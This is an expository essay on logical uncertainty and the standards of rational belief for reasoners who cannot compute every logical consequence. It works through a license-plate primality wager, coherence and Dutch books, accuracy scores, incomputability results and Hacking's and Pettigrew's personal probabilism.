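# Standards of Good Reasoning for Agents That Cannot Compute Every Logical Consequence

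## What deductive limits are and why probability theory leaves them out

An agent has deductive limits when it cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Every person and every computer has these limits, but the two standard formal theories of rational belief describe agents without them. In probability theory, a rational agent is certain of every logical truth. In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it has not ruled out. Anything that follows from its knowledge is also true in those situations, so the agent knows that too. Agents in both theories have what philosophers call logical omniscience, meaning that they believe, or are certain of, every logical truth and every consequence of their beliefs.

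No real reasoner is logically omniscient, which leaves open what counts as good reasoning for real ones. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Some later proposals keep omniscience as an ideal to approach. Others require only that an agent's beliefs fit together as far as it has worked them out, or that it draw inferences that take only a few steps. More recent proposals, mostly from computer science, judge a reasoner by its performance over many questions, sometimes compared with that of the best program its hardware could run.

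### A wager on a license plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) introduces the problem with a story. Two friends out walking see a car with the license plate 7614829. One claims that the number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) and offers a bet at 10 to 1. The other will lose 1 if the number is composite and win 10 if it is prime. Neither can test a seven-digit number in their head, so the friend who offers the bet must be guessing.

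The other friend can still do some arithmetic. By the prime number theorem, roughly one in every ln N whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 7614829 is about 15.8, the starting figure is a little over 6%. The number is odd. Half of all numbers are odd and so are practically all primes, which doubles the figure. Two thirds of the remaining numbers are not divisible by 3, and 7614829 is among them, so the figure rises by a factor of 3/2. The same reasoning for 5 gives a factor of 5/4:

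(1/ln 7614829) × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24

Kosoy and Appel give 22%, which is what you get by rounding the first factor down to 0.06. Either figure is well above the 1 in 11 at which the bet breaks even, so the walker accepts, and loses because the number is 271 × 28099. Someone dividing it by each prime in turn would have found the factor 271 on the 58th try.

The figure of 0.24 is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, but it is hard to say what it measures. If probability means frequency, there is nothing to count, because 7614829 is either prime or not. The Bayesian view, on which probability measures confidence, looks more promising, but Kosoy and Appel point out that its classical version recognizes only one source of uncertainty, lack of information. The walker is uncertain for a different reason. The seven digits are all the information needed to determine whether the number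 is prime, but the walker hasn't done the computation.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that more thinking could remove without any new observation. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty about the world by imagining a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, in which case only looking at the coin will help. Or we may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we have not worked that out. Most practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty.

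Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, connect logical uncertainty with an agent's size relative to its world. They describe a video-game player who can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. But an agent that is part of the world it reasons about is smaller than that world, so it cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about the world, let alone trace the consequences of many.

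### Constraints and scores for credences

A set of credences is coherent when it obeys the axioms of probability. The mathematician Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states these axioms for sentences. Writing Pr(A) for the credence in A, they are:

- Pr(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- Pr(A) = Pr(B) if A and B are logically equivalent.
- Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B).

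The credences in a sentence and its negation therefore add up to 1, so an agent with a credence of 0.24 that the number is prime has a credence of 0.76 that it is composite.

The usual defence of the axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.24 in "prime" and 0.86 in "composite". They will pay 24 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the number is prime and 86 cents for one worth $1 if it is composite. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $1.10 to get $1.

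Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning. After learning E, the new credence in H is the old Pr(H and E) divided by the old Pr(E). The last step of the walker's estimate uses this rule. Before the test for divisibility by 5, the credence that the number was prime was about 0.19. Practically all primes pass the test, so Pr(H and E) is also about 0.19. Four in five numbers pass, so Pr(E) is 0.8. The new credence is therefore 0.19/0.8, or about 0.24.

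Two further tools, the Brier score and calibration, compare credences with the facts. The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), and lower is better. The walker's credence of 0.24 in a false statement scores about 0.06, while a credence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Calibration applies to many statements at once. Of the statements to which a calibrated agent gives credence p, about a fraction p are true, so about 24 of every 100 plates that receive 0.24 should be prime. Calibration is a weak test by itself, because someone who gave every number of this size 6%, without dividing by anything, would be calibrated too. That person's average Brier score would be about 0.059, which is worse than the 0.048 or so for someone who first divides by 2, 3 and 5.

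### How the axioms imply omniscience

By every one of these measures except coherence, the walker has reasoned respectably. The trouble with coherence takes three lines, which Garrabrant and colleagues set out for a digit of π and which work equally well for the plate:

1. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
2. "1 + 1 = 2" implies every truth of arithmetic, including "7614829 is composite".
3. Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1, so Pr(7614829 is composite) = 1.

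The first line holds because B is true in every case in which A is true, and perhaps in others. The second holds because one sentence logically implies another if there is no possible case in which the first is true and the second false. There is no possible case in which 7614829 is prime, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is not prime, even though knowing that 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't help anyone factorize a number. The only coherent credence in "prime" is therefore 0.

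The walker's 0.24 is therefore open to a Dutch book made of a single bet. If someone sells the walker the "prime" ticket for 24 cents, the walker cannot win the money back, although the seller would need the factorization to know this. Conditionalization fails too, because it lets a coherent agent learn from observation but not from thinking. "7614829 is not divisible by 5" is a truth of arithmetic, so a coherent agent gives it credence 1 from the start, and conditioning on it means dividing by 1, which changes nothing.

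Coherence allows uncertainty about sentences that the axioms of arithmetic leave unsettled. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that coherent credences amount to a weighting of the different structures that satisfy the axioms. A coherent agent may be uncertain where these structures disagree, for instance about whether the axioms are consistent. The structures all agree on the digits of π and the factors of a license plate number, so a coherent agent cannot be uncertain about those.

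Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*, put this problem in terms of money. He was criticizing his own theory, which *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) calls the most popular framework in research on decision-making. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A guess is worth $1 on average and a computed answer is worth $10, so the computation is worth at most $9, and a sensible person would guess rather than pay $20 to compute. The theory cannot represent this tradeoff, because an agent that satisfies it is already certain of the digit and would gain nothing by computing it. Savage asked whether one could repair the theory by "making allowance within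 it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would "entail paradox".

In reply, Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, proposed requiring coherence only relative to what the person has worked out. Hacking also pointed out that effort is not the only obstacle. There is a method for finding the digit of π, but it takes too much effort. In other cases, nobody knows a method for finding out whether a hypothesis follows from the evidence, or somebody does but the person deciding does not.

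### What no program can decide, and what takes too long

Some deductive limits would remain no matter how fast the machine was. No program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether the standard axioms prove it. If a program could do this, it could also determine whether any given computer program p eventually stops, because an arithmetical sentence can state that p stops. If p does stop, a record of its run can serve as a proof of that sentence. If p never stops, the sentence is false, and sound axioms do not prove it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every p, whether p stops, since one could use such a program to build another that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.

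A program can still list the theorems one after another, so a patient reasoner will meet each of them eventually. But the reasoner has no deadline after which it can give up on a sentence that has not appeared. Kosoy and Appel think this matters to whether credences in mathematics make sense at all. They contrast a bet on the license plate, which can be settled after a known amount of work, with the claim that there are no odd perfect numbers (a perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). A search might turn up a counterexample but could never confirm that there is none, and when they wrote, nobody knew whether a proof existed or how long it would take to find. The problem is worse for the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. They find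 it much less clear that a probability means anything for either of these claims than for the license plate.

A program can decide some other questions, but only after an impractical amount of work. Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of length n the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trial division is not efficient in this sense, because it can take on the order of 10^(d/2) divisions for a number with d digits. That is manageable for a license plate number but impractical for a 200-digit number. Efficient tests for primality do exist, so the walker's difficulty comes from the walker's own limits rather than from the question itself.

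For other problems, nobody knows an efficient method. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each of the form "at least one of these three holds", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values meets all the conditions. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, about 10³⁰ when n is 100. The class NP contains the problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and P versus NP is the question of whether it has a polynomial-time method. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. The refutation lowered the known bound on its running time to 2^O(n/√log n) (Strassle 2026, *Simulating Nondeterministic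 Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*) but left P versus NP open.

An agent could be coherent about n true-or-false variables with very little computation by picking one assignment and being certain of it, but that would be absurdly dogmatic. Suppose instead that the agent keeps at least a little credence in everything that is logically possible. Its credence that all the conditions in a list hold is then 0 exactly when no assignment meets them all, so it has to solve 3-SAT to get its credences right. An agent that is both coherent and open-minded therefore faces an NP-hard task even in the simplest part of logic.

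### What a standard judges, and what it is for

Garrabrant and colleagues remark that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution in this field, and that researchers often instead list properties a good reasoner should intuitively have. Their own list includes the requirements that credences not be extreme without proof and that the method of assigning them be computable. The first requirement applies to a state of belief and the second to a way of reasoning, and an agent may do well on one and badly on the other.

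In the wager, a friend who offers 10 to 1 against "prime" should have a credence in it of at most 1/11, which gives a Brier score below 0.01. The walker's score was about 0.06, so the friend's belief was more accurate. But the friend's guess has no merit as reasoning, while the walker's method would do well over a long series of plates.

One can also judge a reasoner's design, meaning which methods it has, when it uses them and how long it keeps going. Demski and Garrabrant take this approach when they ask what it would mean to build an agent that learns and pursues goals in a world larger than itself. Stopping after the division by 5 is a good habit for someone who bets a dollar on a walk, but it would ruin someone who staked their savings on license plates every day, who would do better to carry a calculator. Whether a design is good depends on the bets the reasoner will face and on how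 much time and effort thinking takes, and the axioms of probability include neither.

A standard can be used to evaluate a reasoner or to guide one. "Be certain of every truth of arithmetic" works for evaluation, since anyone who has the factorization can use it to mark the walker's credence of 0.24 as an error. It cannot guide the walker, who does not know whether it calls for a credence of 0 or 1. The walker can follow "Try the small primes first, and stop when another division would take more effort than its likely benefit justifies," although estimating that benefit also takes effort.

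## Full coherence as an ideal that limited reasoners approach

A standard may describe perfect reasoning even if limited reasoners cannot use it as a guide. Many philosophers therefore keep the probability axioms, which require certainty in every logical truth, as an ideal. Since everyone falls short of this ideal, these philosophers then have to explain how far short people fall and why that matters.

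### Why ignorance of logic might be a failing

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends a strong version of this view, on which rationality requires certainty of every logical truth but not knowledge of every fact about the world. Richard Foley had objected in 1993 that the two cases look alike. Knowing every empirical fact would also be an ideal that people could approach more or less closely, yet nobody calls a person irrational for not knowing what is in a closed box.

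Smithies answers with an example that David Christensen published in 2004. Kelly knows that a grizzly bear cub is close by and that cubs mean danger for anyone near them, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry knows that being near a cub is dangerous but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Generalizing from cases like hers, Christensen says that much bad thinking consists in ignoring how the truth of one claim is related to the truth of another, as when someone is more confident of a conjunction than of one of its parts. A person who never made this kind of mistake would be logically omniscient, but would still have to learn facts about the world, such as where the bears are, by observation.

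Smithies also imagines a deceiving demon. If the demon gives someone false sensory experiences, her beliefs about the world will be wrong, but she may be reasoning perfectly well. If it instead makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them for that reason, her reasoning is damaged. On Smithies's account, the difference is that experience, which can mislead, justifies beliefs about the world, whereas a logical truth itself justifies belief in it, whether or not it seems true to anyone. Someone who doubts a logical truth therefore always goes against the reasons she has.

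These examples are most persuasive for elementary logic. Kelly misses a single step, and the demon's victim accepts contradictions. Finding the factor 271, by contrast, takes 58 divisions. Each division is fairly easy, but Christensen's argument applies to the factorization only if someone who ought to take any one easy step also ought to take any number of them.

Another objection is that nobody can be required to do the impossible. Smithies replies that people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, are irrational even though they cannot help it. Ideals of morality and chess may also be out of human reach, but they are still useful for judging conduct and play. As Christensen put it, "we need not grade on effort". Smithies distinguishes a thin sense of "ought", in which a standard applies to people whether or not they can meet it, from a thick sense,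 in which people ought to do only what others could fairly blame them for not doing.

An action can be rational by ideal standards but not by ordinary ones. In a case from Christensen, someone proves a fairly complex theorem of logic and checks the proof several times. Christensen thinks she should not bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. Smithies agrees that she should refuse by ordinary standards, because someone who makes mistakes and regularly takes such bets will end up homeless, but holds that she should accept by ideal standards. On this account, the ordinarily rational option is the one that ranks highest by ideal standards among those the person can reach by good enough reasoning.

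*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) also holds that ideal and ordinary standards share one ranking, and compares them with the rules of a library. Kerry ought to return her books by 6:00. Given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These statements are consistent because the second takes more of Kerry's situation as fixed. Similarly, a person ought to remember all her evidence, but given that she has forgotten some, she ought to have credences that fit what she remembers.

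Carr argues for the ideal on the grounds that it alone is independent of convention and context. Once we excuse some limitations, we have to choose which ones (we usually excuse poor memory but not prejudice), and Carr thinks there is no privileged way to choose. Carr also replies to those who would treat all standards of reasoning as conventions for getting at the truth. If people had fewer limitations, other conventions would serve that purpose better, and if the limitations were removed one by one, the best conventions would eventually become the ideal norms. So a full explanation of why our ordinary standards are good has to mention the ideal.

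### Measuring the shortfall

An ideal of coherence can be used to evaluate real people only if it distinguishes better from worse among those who fall short of it. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) points out that the standard theory only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent. Zynda (1996) compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but the specification is still useful because parts closer to it work better. The comparison holds only if credences also become better in some way as they get closer to coherence.

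Someone with credence 0.7 in A and 0.6 in not-A will pay $1.30 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1 if A is false. Only one ticket can pay out, so they lose 30 cents whatever happens. Doubling the stakes would double the loss, so one common measure of incoherence divides the loss by the total stakes, here $2, which gives 0.15.

Incoherence can also be measured as the distance to the nearest coherent pair of credences. The coherent pairs are those that add up to 1, and the nearest to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45), which takes 0.15 off each credence. The squared distance between them is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. The table gives each pair's total Brier score, the sum of its scores for A and not-A.

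| Credences in A and not-A | Sure loss on two $1 tickets | Brier score if A is true | Brier score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 | $0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | none | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | none | 0.02 | 1.62 |

An agent with credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in not-A can improve its Brier score by 0.045, whether A is true or false, by moving to the nearest coherent pair, (0.55, 0.45). The Brier score is the squared distance from the credences to the correct point, which is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false. Both points lie on the line of coherent pairs, and the shortest path from (0.7, 0.6) to that line meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, taking this path reduces the squared distance to either point by the squared length of the path. No other change guarantees as large an improvement. Moving to (0.9, 0.1) also removes the incoherence, but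 it improves the score if A is true and worsens it if A is false.

De Bona and Staffel proved a general version of this result in 2017. They showed that any step straight towards the nearest coherent credences, even a partial one, makes a person less incoherent and more accurate whatever the facts are, provided that the score and the measure of distance meet certain conditions. The score must be a sum over sentences, continuous, convex and strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects their own to score best. The measure of distance must be the one derived from the score. The Brier score meets these conditions. The theorem does not cover other ways of becoming more coherent.

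The guaranteed improvement may also be the wrong one to make. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), and moving there improves his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands. But given what Joshua knows, he should move to (0.2, 0.8), which has an expected score of 0.32.

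Konek shows that the move to (0.5, 0.5) can also make Joshua's decisions worse. Suppose he must choose between a safe option, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The risky option is worth more on average, 4.6 against 3.8. If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he chooses it at 0.2 but switches to the safe option once that credence passes 1/3. Moving to 0.5 therefore makes him choose the worse option, even though it makes him harder to exploit. Konek concludes that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, and proposes using scores like Brier's for that purpose as well.

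Babic, a decision theorist, objects that grades of incoherence depend too much on luck, because conditionalization can make an incoherent person either more or less incoherent, depending on what they happen to learn. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 10% chance of rain, but gives 6% to "rain, and the match goes ahead" and 6% to "rain, and the match is off", which add up to 12%. They split the remaining 90% evenly between a dry day with a match and a dry day without one. If it stays dry, conditionalization gives them 50% for each outcome, which is coherent. If it rains, it gives them 60% for each, and the excess grows from 2 percentage points to 20.

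### Whether more deduction brings a reasoner closer

The distance measure gives odd results when applied to mathematics. If coherence includes the truths of arithmetic, the nearest coherent credences for the license plate are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The theorem then supports moving towards the right answer, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know what it is. If coherence covers only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", the walker's credences of 0.24 and 0.76 are already coherent, so the theorem gives no reason to change them.

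The walker could still do more arithmetic. The next primes are 7, 11 and 13, and none of them divides 7614829. By the same reasoning as before, these results multiply the estimate by 7/6, 11/10 and 13/12, which raises it from about 24% to about 33%. The estimate keeps rising as each prime fails to divide the number, and it reaches about 64% after 269. Then the walker finds that 271 divides the number, and the estimate falls to 0. The Brier score rises from about 0.06 after the division by 5 to 0.11 after 13 and 0.40 after 269. So in this case, 57 correct deductions in a row move the walker further from the truth before the 58th shows that the number is not prime.

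On average, though, dividing further helps. Over all numbers of this size, continuing from 5 to 13 lowers the average Brier score from about 0.048 to 0.042, and continuing to 269 lowers it to a little over 0.02. Most composite numbers have a small factor, so a few divisions are enough to show that they are composite. A person deciding whether to do more arithmetic can expect it to improve their score, but it may not do so for the particular number they are testing.

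The expectation also depends on who chooses the deductions. Suppose a friend who knows the factorization truthfully tells the walker that the number is not divisible by 7, 11, and so on up to 269. If the walker takes these for the results of an ordinary search, their credence that the number is prime will rise from 24% to 64%. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes starting credences for logical sentences, designed by Sam Eisenstat, that such a friend cannot manipulate at will and that still become coherent in the long run.

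More careful thinking can make a person less coherent. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), argues that after a point, changes in reasoning that raise expected accuracy often raise expected incoherence too. This can happen when someone thinks hard about one question and neglects another with the same answer. Suppose the number on the plate also appears in a file in base 16, as 74316D, and the walker gives each number a 6% chance of being prime without noticing that they are the same. Checking whether the first is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 improves expected accuracy, but when none of them divides it, the walker has credences of 24% and 6% in equivalent claims.

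Smithies accepts that people shouldn't be graded by how close their credences are to the ideal ones. Someone given a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that they can do no better than chance at telling them apart, can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in each. Someone who guessed and got lucky would be closer to the ideal credences but would have reasoned worse. Smithies therefore grades credences by how closely the reasoning behind them approximates ideal reasoning. By that measure, the walker makes progress with every division, even while the estimate moves the wrong way.

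Carr also denies that the second-best credences must be the ones closest to the best. In Carr's example, a character called Fictional Lagrange infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. An ideal reasoner could infer this theorem in one step, but in a human the same leap looks like a lucky guess, and ordinary standards forbid it. Smithies and Carr both rank omniscience highest but use something else to rank the people who fall short of it. Smithies uses the quality of their reasoning, while Carr thinks the ranking depends partly on which rules of inference a community has agreed to trust.

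### Why no program can compute ideal credences

So far the obstacle has been effort, and a faster reasoner would have less of it to worry about. There are also mathematical limits. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study credences in sentences about whole numbers, using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for these numbers. They ask for two things:

- Every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1.
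- If Peano arithmetic proves that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities.

They prove that no program can compute probabilities that meet both conditions. The proof shows that such a program would make it possible to do something that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out:

1. Put all the sentences of arithmetic in a list. Go through it and select either each sentence or its negation, so that the probability of everything selected so far, taken together, stays above 0.
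2. There is always a suitable choice. The probability of the selection so far equals its probability together with the next sentence plus its probability together with that sentence's negation, so at least one of these is above 0. A program can find one by computing both more and more precisely until one is clearly positive.
3. Anything that Peano arithmetic refutes has probability 0, so it never refutes any finite part of the selection. The whole selection is therefore consistent with Peano arithmetic, and it settles every sentence.
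4. By Gödel's theorem, no program can generate a selection like this.

Some probabilities that meet both conditions are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, although it may never be clear that they have settled. One method goes through the list and accepts each sentence unless Peano arithmetic and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. No program can decide whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none and correct itself if it finds one. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. Because conditionalization cannot change credences of 0 and 1, Mercier and colleagues then take a weighted average of several such assignments, each starting from different assumptions about observable facts. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* recounts that Abram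 Demski had already proposed another coherent assignment in 2012, which a program can also approximate.

Mercier and colleagues do not think this is good enough. No one can say at any stage how far the current guess is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on methods that are exactly right only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks.

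A further condition, which the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, makes matters worse. It requires the probability of a general claim, such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", to be the limit of the probabilities that the claim holds for the first 10 numbers, the first 100, the first 1,000 and so on. This seems reasonable, since the claim is only about those numbers. The two earlier conditions do not imply it, because some structures satisfy the Peano axioms but contain extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers, and a coherent agent may think that one of these elements is odd and perfect. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) gives an equivalent form of the condition for a richer logic. This form requires giving probability 0 to interpretations in which two different functions agree on every input that the language can name.

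Adding Gaifman's condition forces the agent to give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Suppose there are no odd perfect numbers. A finite calculation shows that any given number is not an odd perfect number, so Peano arithmetic proves this for the first 10 numbers, the first 100 and so on, and each of these statements has probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, the general claim must then have probability 1 too. If there is instead an odd perfect number, Peano arithmetic proves that there is, and the general claim has probability 0. The same argument then works for claims with two layers of generality, such as "for every number there is a larger prime", then for three layers, and so on.

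Mercier and colleagues conclude that no formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities. If one could, it would also define truth in arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula does. This result is much stronger than saying that no program can compute the probabilities, because formulas of arithmetic can define everything that is computable, everything that is computable in the limit, and much more. Gaifman and Marc Snir had tried in 1982 to avoid the difficulty by requiring a definition only for simple sentences about observations, which determine all the other probabilities. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up on defining credences in mathematical claims, which were the reason for including arithmetic.

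Will Sawin and Demski found in 2013 that if coherent credences are computable in the limit and satisfy a certain part of Gaifman's condition, they must be very low for some true claims. Suppose a program's credences settle down to coherent values, and that it becomes certain of every true claim of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is a finite calculation. Then, however low a threshold you choose, its final credence in some true claim of the form "for every n there is an m that passes this test" falls below it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released the report of this result in 2014 (MIRI's *New report* (2014)).

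The reason is that the program could otherwise be used to tell true claims of the second form from false ones, which no program can do for all such claims, even in the limit. If a claim of the second form is false, there is some n for which every m fails. That is a true claim of the first form, so the program becomes certain of it, and coherence brings its credence in the false claim down to 0. If its credence in every true claim of the second form ended up above 1%, one could then tell the true ones from the false ones in the limit by checking whether the credence stayed above 0.5%. The same argument works for any positive figure in place of 1%.

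### Whether an uncomputable ideal can still evaluate

Smithies knows that no program can decide every question of logic but does not think this counts against the ideal. The comparison with chess is less helpful here, because a large enough computer could in principle play perfect chess, while no computer could have the credences that Mercier and colleagues describe. Still, judging one credence does not require computing all of them. Multiplying 271 by 28099 is enough to show that 0.24 was too high, and adding 0.7 to 0.6 is enough to show that something is wrong. Mercier and colleagues want more from a theory of probability because they start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proposal to treat such a theory as the design for a machine that learns, and probabilities that no machine can compute are useless for that purpose.

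It is less clear how much the ideal helps us evaluate limited reasoners. Carr discusses an objection, originally from Amartya Sen's work on justice, that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Likewise, if two people estimate whether license plate numbers are prime, we can compare their Brier scores once someone has factorized the numbers. That comparison requires the answers but not the idea of an omniscient agent. Where no answer is available, the ideal seldom helps. If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, coherent agents can disagree about it. Gaifman's condition would settle the disagreement in favour of the truth, but there is no general method for finding the truth.

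Mercier and colleagues end by looking for something weaker than full coherence that a program could compute. They want to keep some logical structure, because a logical language would be pointless if credences ignored it. One of their suggestions is to stop requiring an agent to know every theorem, and require only that it be certain of B if it has learned both A and that A implies B.

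## Coherence relative to what the reasoner has worked out

Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring certainty only about consequences that the agent has learned. Hacking made a similar proposal in 1967, which kept the laws of probability but limited when they apply. Under his proposal, a person must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one. Her credence in "A or B" must be the sum of her credences in A and in B only if she knows that A and B are not both true. The walker, who has not factorized 7614829, breaks neither rule by having a credence of 0.24 that it is prime.

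### A bookie who knows more than the agent

Defenders of the axioms take a Dutch book to be a set of bets that loses money in every logically possible situation, which is why the walker's 24-cent ticket counts as one. But a bookie who knows the factorization has the same kind of advantage as one who takes bets on a race after hearing the result. Losing to such a bookie shows that you knew less, and you may still have been rational to bet. Hacking therefore counted every situation that the agent has not yet ruled out, and called these situations personally possible. (Logical induction, a later proposal, weakens the test in another way, by limiting what the bookie can compute.)

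The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who developed Hacking's idea in 2021, defends it by asking which possible worlds should count when we call a choice irrational. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational. Counting every world possible in the broadest sense is still too strict. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no possible world in which Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture was not. Someone who doesn't know about the name change can still reasonably bet as if there were. Pettigrew thinks counting only the logically possible worlds makes the same mistake, because it also judges the agent from a better-informed position than the agent's own. On his view, a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every world the agent has not ruled out by looking, calculating or reflecting. Some of these worlds may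 be logically impossible, such as one in which the axioms of arithmetic are true and there are finitely many primes. A world only has to make each sentence in which the agent has a credence either true or false.

The mathematics of the Dutch book argument also applies to personally possible worlds. Each world can be written as a list of truth values, with 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one. De Finetti proved that an agent is safe from a Dutch book over a given set of worlds exactly when the agent's credences are a weighted average of these lists. If the worlds are the logically possible ones, this gives the ordinary probability axioms. If they are the personally possible ones, it gives a weaker requirement that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. The walker has two personally possible worlds, one in which the number is prime and one in which it is composite, and weighting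 them 0.24 and 0.76 produces the walker's credences. No weights produce credences of 0.24 and 0.86, so someone who knows that the number is one or the other can still be criticized for having them.

The argument from accuracy changes in the same way. In every logically possible world, lowering the credence in "prime" from 0.24 to 0 improves the Brier score. In the walker's two worlds, it improves the score if the number is composite but worsens it from 0.58 to 1 if the number is prime. Predd and colleagues published a general theorem in 2009. For a given set of worlds, some other credences are more accurate in every world if and only if the agent's credences are not a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds.

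### Learning that a row of the table is impossible

Suppose a student has credences in three sentences about a number in a sealed envelope. A is "the number is a perfect square", B is "the number is divisible by 3 but not by 9", and C is "A or B", written in a logical notation that the student can't yet read. All eight ways of assigning truth values to the three sentences are personally possible for the student, so Personal Probabilism permits any credences, even a lower one in C than in A. Once the student learns to read C, only four of those assignments remain personally possible. The credence in C must now be at least as high as the credence in A and the credence in B, and no higher than their sum.

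The student then realizes that A and B cannot both be true, because a square divisible by 3 is also divisible by 9. The table uses weights from one of Pettigrew's examples.

| A | B | A or B | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2/12 | 0 |
| true | false | true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| false | true | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| false | false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The student removes the top row and divides the remaining weights by their total, 10/12, so that they add up to 1 again. The credence in A falls from 1/4 to 1/10, the credence in B from 2/3 to 3/5, and the credence in "A or B" from 3/4 to 7/10, which is now the sum of the other two. This update, called superconditioning, works like conditionalization but does not require a prior credence in any sentence stating that A and B exclude each other. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to update in another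 way is open to a Dutch book made of bets placed before and after the discovery.

The rule gives much less guidance to someone who has worked out very little. The student's three credences determine all the weights in the table (the top one, for example, is 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6), but not the weights of the original eight worlds. Suppose the student starts with a credence of 1/2 in each sentence. These credences fit a weighting that gives half to the world where all three sentences are true and half to the world where all three are false. Learning to read C then changes nothing. The same credences also fit a weighting that gives half to the world where only B is false and half to the world where only B is true. Learning that C means "A or B" rules out the world where only B is true, so the student becomes certain that the number is a perfect square. Pettigrew's rule permits both responses,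 although learning to read a formula provides no evidence about the number in the envelope.

### Mercury's orbit and the problem of old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesian theory cannot explain how scientists commonly support theories with evidence they already know. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained the advance of Mercury's perihelion, a slow shift in the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun. Astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence supports a hypothesis if conditioning on the evidence raises the credence in the hypothesis. But Einstein already had credence 1 in the shift, so conditioning on it could not change his credence in general relativity.

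In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber argues that the discovery that H implies E raises a scientist's confidence in such cases. A logically omniscient scientist could never make this discovery, because they would see at once which known facts a new theory implied. Bayesians had usually treated omniscience as a harmless simplification in a theory of learning from observation. Garber concluded that such a theory also needs an account of how people learn logical truths.

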